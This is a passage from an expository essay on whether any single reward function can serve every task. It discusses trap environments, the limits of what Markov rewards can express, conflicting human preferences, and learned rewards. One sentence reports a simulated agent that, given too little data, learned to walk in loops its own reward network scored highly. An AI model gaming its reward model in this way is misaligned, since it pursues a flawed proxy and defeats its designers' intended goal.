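Until the agent opens the door, its experience is the same in both worlds, so any intrinsic reward based on that experience is the same too. If a novelty bonus makes the agent open the door, the agent loses 100 in the second world, and if some other reward keeps it at the lever, it loses 98 in the first.

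The argument is valid, but it applies to every kind of agent, since no learning method could do best in both worlds without advance information. In a discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant concludes from the paper that even a weak guarantee of optimal behaviour in every environment is too much to require, because the agent has to try everything once. The discussion also covers a different standard, good results over a distribution of environments that reflects what the designer expects.

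To apply that standard to the example, suppose half of all such doors are traps. Always opening the door then returns 99 on average, slightly less than the 100 for staying. But if 90% of traps and only 10% of good rooms have red doors, and the rest have blue ones, an agent can open only the blue doors. Its average return rises to 139, compared with 149 for an agent that always knows what is behind the door. A search over many such worlds could find a reward that encourages this behaviour, with a bonus for opening new blue doors and a penalty for opening red ones. The reward would fail in a world where the colours were reversed, but this matters only if the agent is likely to enter one.

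The argument also weakens if agents can recover from their mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) links recoverability to sublinear regret, meaning that an agent's average loss per step tends to zero. If the agent could leave the trap after 10 steps, opening the door in the bad world would reduce its reward by only about 10.5. Opening the door would then be worthwhile unless more than about 90% of doors were traps, compared with just under 50% if the trap were permanent.

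Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, where it would have nothing left to learn. But the agent can avoid a trap only if it can foresee it. If the two worlds are equally likely and the agent already understands the lever, it would learn one bit by opening the door and nothing by staying, so it opens the door.

### Goals that a reward can't express

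A reward can't transfer across all tasks if no reward can express some of those tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, can't express some tasks. One example is a robot that must go all the way around a grid in either direction. Its correct next step depends on which way it was already going, and its position doesn't record that.

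Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might visit two tables in turn and have to put a cup on one and a plate on the other, in either order. Let c₁ and p₁ be the rewards for putting the cup or the plate on the first table, and c₂ and p₂ the discounted rewards for the second. A cup followed by a plate must beat two cups, and a plate followed by a cup must beat two plates:

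c₁ + p₂ > c₁ + c₂

p₁ + c₂ > p₁ + p₂.

The first line requires p₂ > c₂ and the second requires c₂ > p₂, so no such reward exists. But if the state also records what is on the first table, the designer can give a reward of 1 for putting the other item on the second table.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out how far this solution extends. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, a utility function u represents them. The reward for a new experience t after a history h can then be

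r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These differences add up to the change in utility over the whole history, so the total reward ranks histories correctly. A reward based only on the latest experience requires a fifth axiom: putting the same experience before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1. Such a factor can shrink a preference for the plate over the cup but can't reverse it, and the two-table task requires a reversal. Bowling and colleagues also formalised this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

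The history-based reward may require a complete memory, which no real agent has. Robometer scores poorly on recurring scenes, which shows how much memory can matter in practice.

Even a perfect memory doesn't let a reward encode goals that violate the four axioms. One axiom requires either a preference or indifference between any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards therefore can't encode goals in which some outcomes are incomparable, as justice and mercy might be for a person.

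Another axiom rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a robot should never accept extra risk of injuring someone to tidy a room. If an injury scores −W and a tidy room scores 1, the robot will accept any risk below 1/W. In a single environment with a finite number of plans, a large enough W prevents the robot from taking such a risk. But for any fixed W, some other environment offers a risk below 1/W, which the robot would take.

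*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that Markov rewards typically can't express tasks that depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point.

These limits matter less if the designer needs only one good policy. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. A designer who is happy with either arrangement of the cup and plate can choose one and reward it. Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter requirement, but it still matters because real agents rarely find the best policy.

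A change in dynamics causes another difficulty. Abel and colleagues describe a task that needs a different state-only reward in each of two worlds. In everyday terms, an agent must press button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right room. In the first world, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so a reward for being in the left room works. In the second world, the buttons' effects are swapped, and only a reward for being in the right room works. This obstacle is narrow because the task specifies which buttons to press, not what pressing them should achieve. A reward of 1 for each correct press would work in both worlds. If the designer just wanted the agent in the left room, a reward for being there would also work in both.

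### People who want opposite things

Suppose Ana wants a window open and Ben wants it closed. A reward that matches Ana's preference must satisfy r(open) > r(closed), and one that matches Ben's must satisfy the reverse. No single reward can do both, however much data or computing power goes into it. This rules out one form of transfer across tasks, but only for a reward whose input doesn't indicate whose preferences apply. A function r(outcome | person) can rank "open" higher for Ana and "closed" higher for Ben. Such information makes correct scores possible but doesn't guarantee them, as the reward models' mistakes on RMGAP's explicit prompts showed.

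If Ana and Ben share the room, knowing what each of them wants doesn't settle what to do. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. They compare this result with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining a group's preferences.

A weighted sum can't favour every reasonable compromise. Suppose a robot cooks either Ana's favourite dish or Ben's each evening, and each person gets 1 for their own favourite and 0 for the other. Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w. The average scores per evening are:

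| Policy | Ana | Ben | Weighted sum | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ana's dish | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Always Ben's dish | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Toss a coin each evening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many people would choose the coin, which is best for whoever is worse off, but no weight makes it score higher than both other policies. If w is 0.5, all three policies tie. At any other weight, the highest-scoring policy always gives the same person their favourite. A reward that also depends on what the robot cooked the night before could favour taking turns, but someone still has to decide that taking turns is fair.

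Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that because values vary so much between cultures and individuals, people must learn much of what they find rewarding. In their simulation, a caregiver rewards an agent for reaching a green square, and the agent trains a network to predict that reward. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, but an agent that trained on its own network's predictions kept going. It also learned to cope with five obstacles instead of one, about as well as an agent that still received the caregiver's reward. But when the network had only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops for which its network predicted high reward.

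Another caregiver could have taught the same agent to prefer a different square. So the procedure for learning a reward could be universal even if the rewards it produces are not.

### All possible environments and the ones people meet

The trap argument shows that every exploratory reward fails in some environment, but not necessarily in one that anyone will meet. Lossless compression has the same limitation. No program can shorten every n-bit file and still recover each original, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Compression programs are still useful because the files people keep are full of patterns.

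A general-purpose intrinsic reward could work for the same reason, if mistakes are usually reversible in the environments agents actually enter and dangers usually come with warning signs. That is an empirical question, and searches for such rewards have so far covered only a small range of games and simulated robots. Abel and colleagues offer a more direct check for a reward that defines a task. Given a finite list of small environments with the same states and actions, their algorithm efficiently finds one Markov reward that expresses the task in all of them, or reports that none exists.

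The argument from conflicting preferences is harder to answer because it applies even when two people in one room disagree about whether the window should be open. A reward can take their wishes as input, but neither a richer environment nor a more curious agent can determine which state of the window is right.
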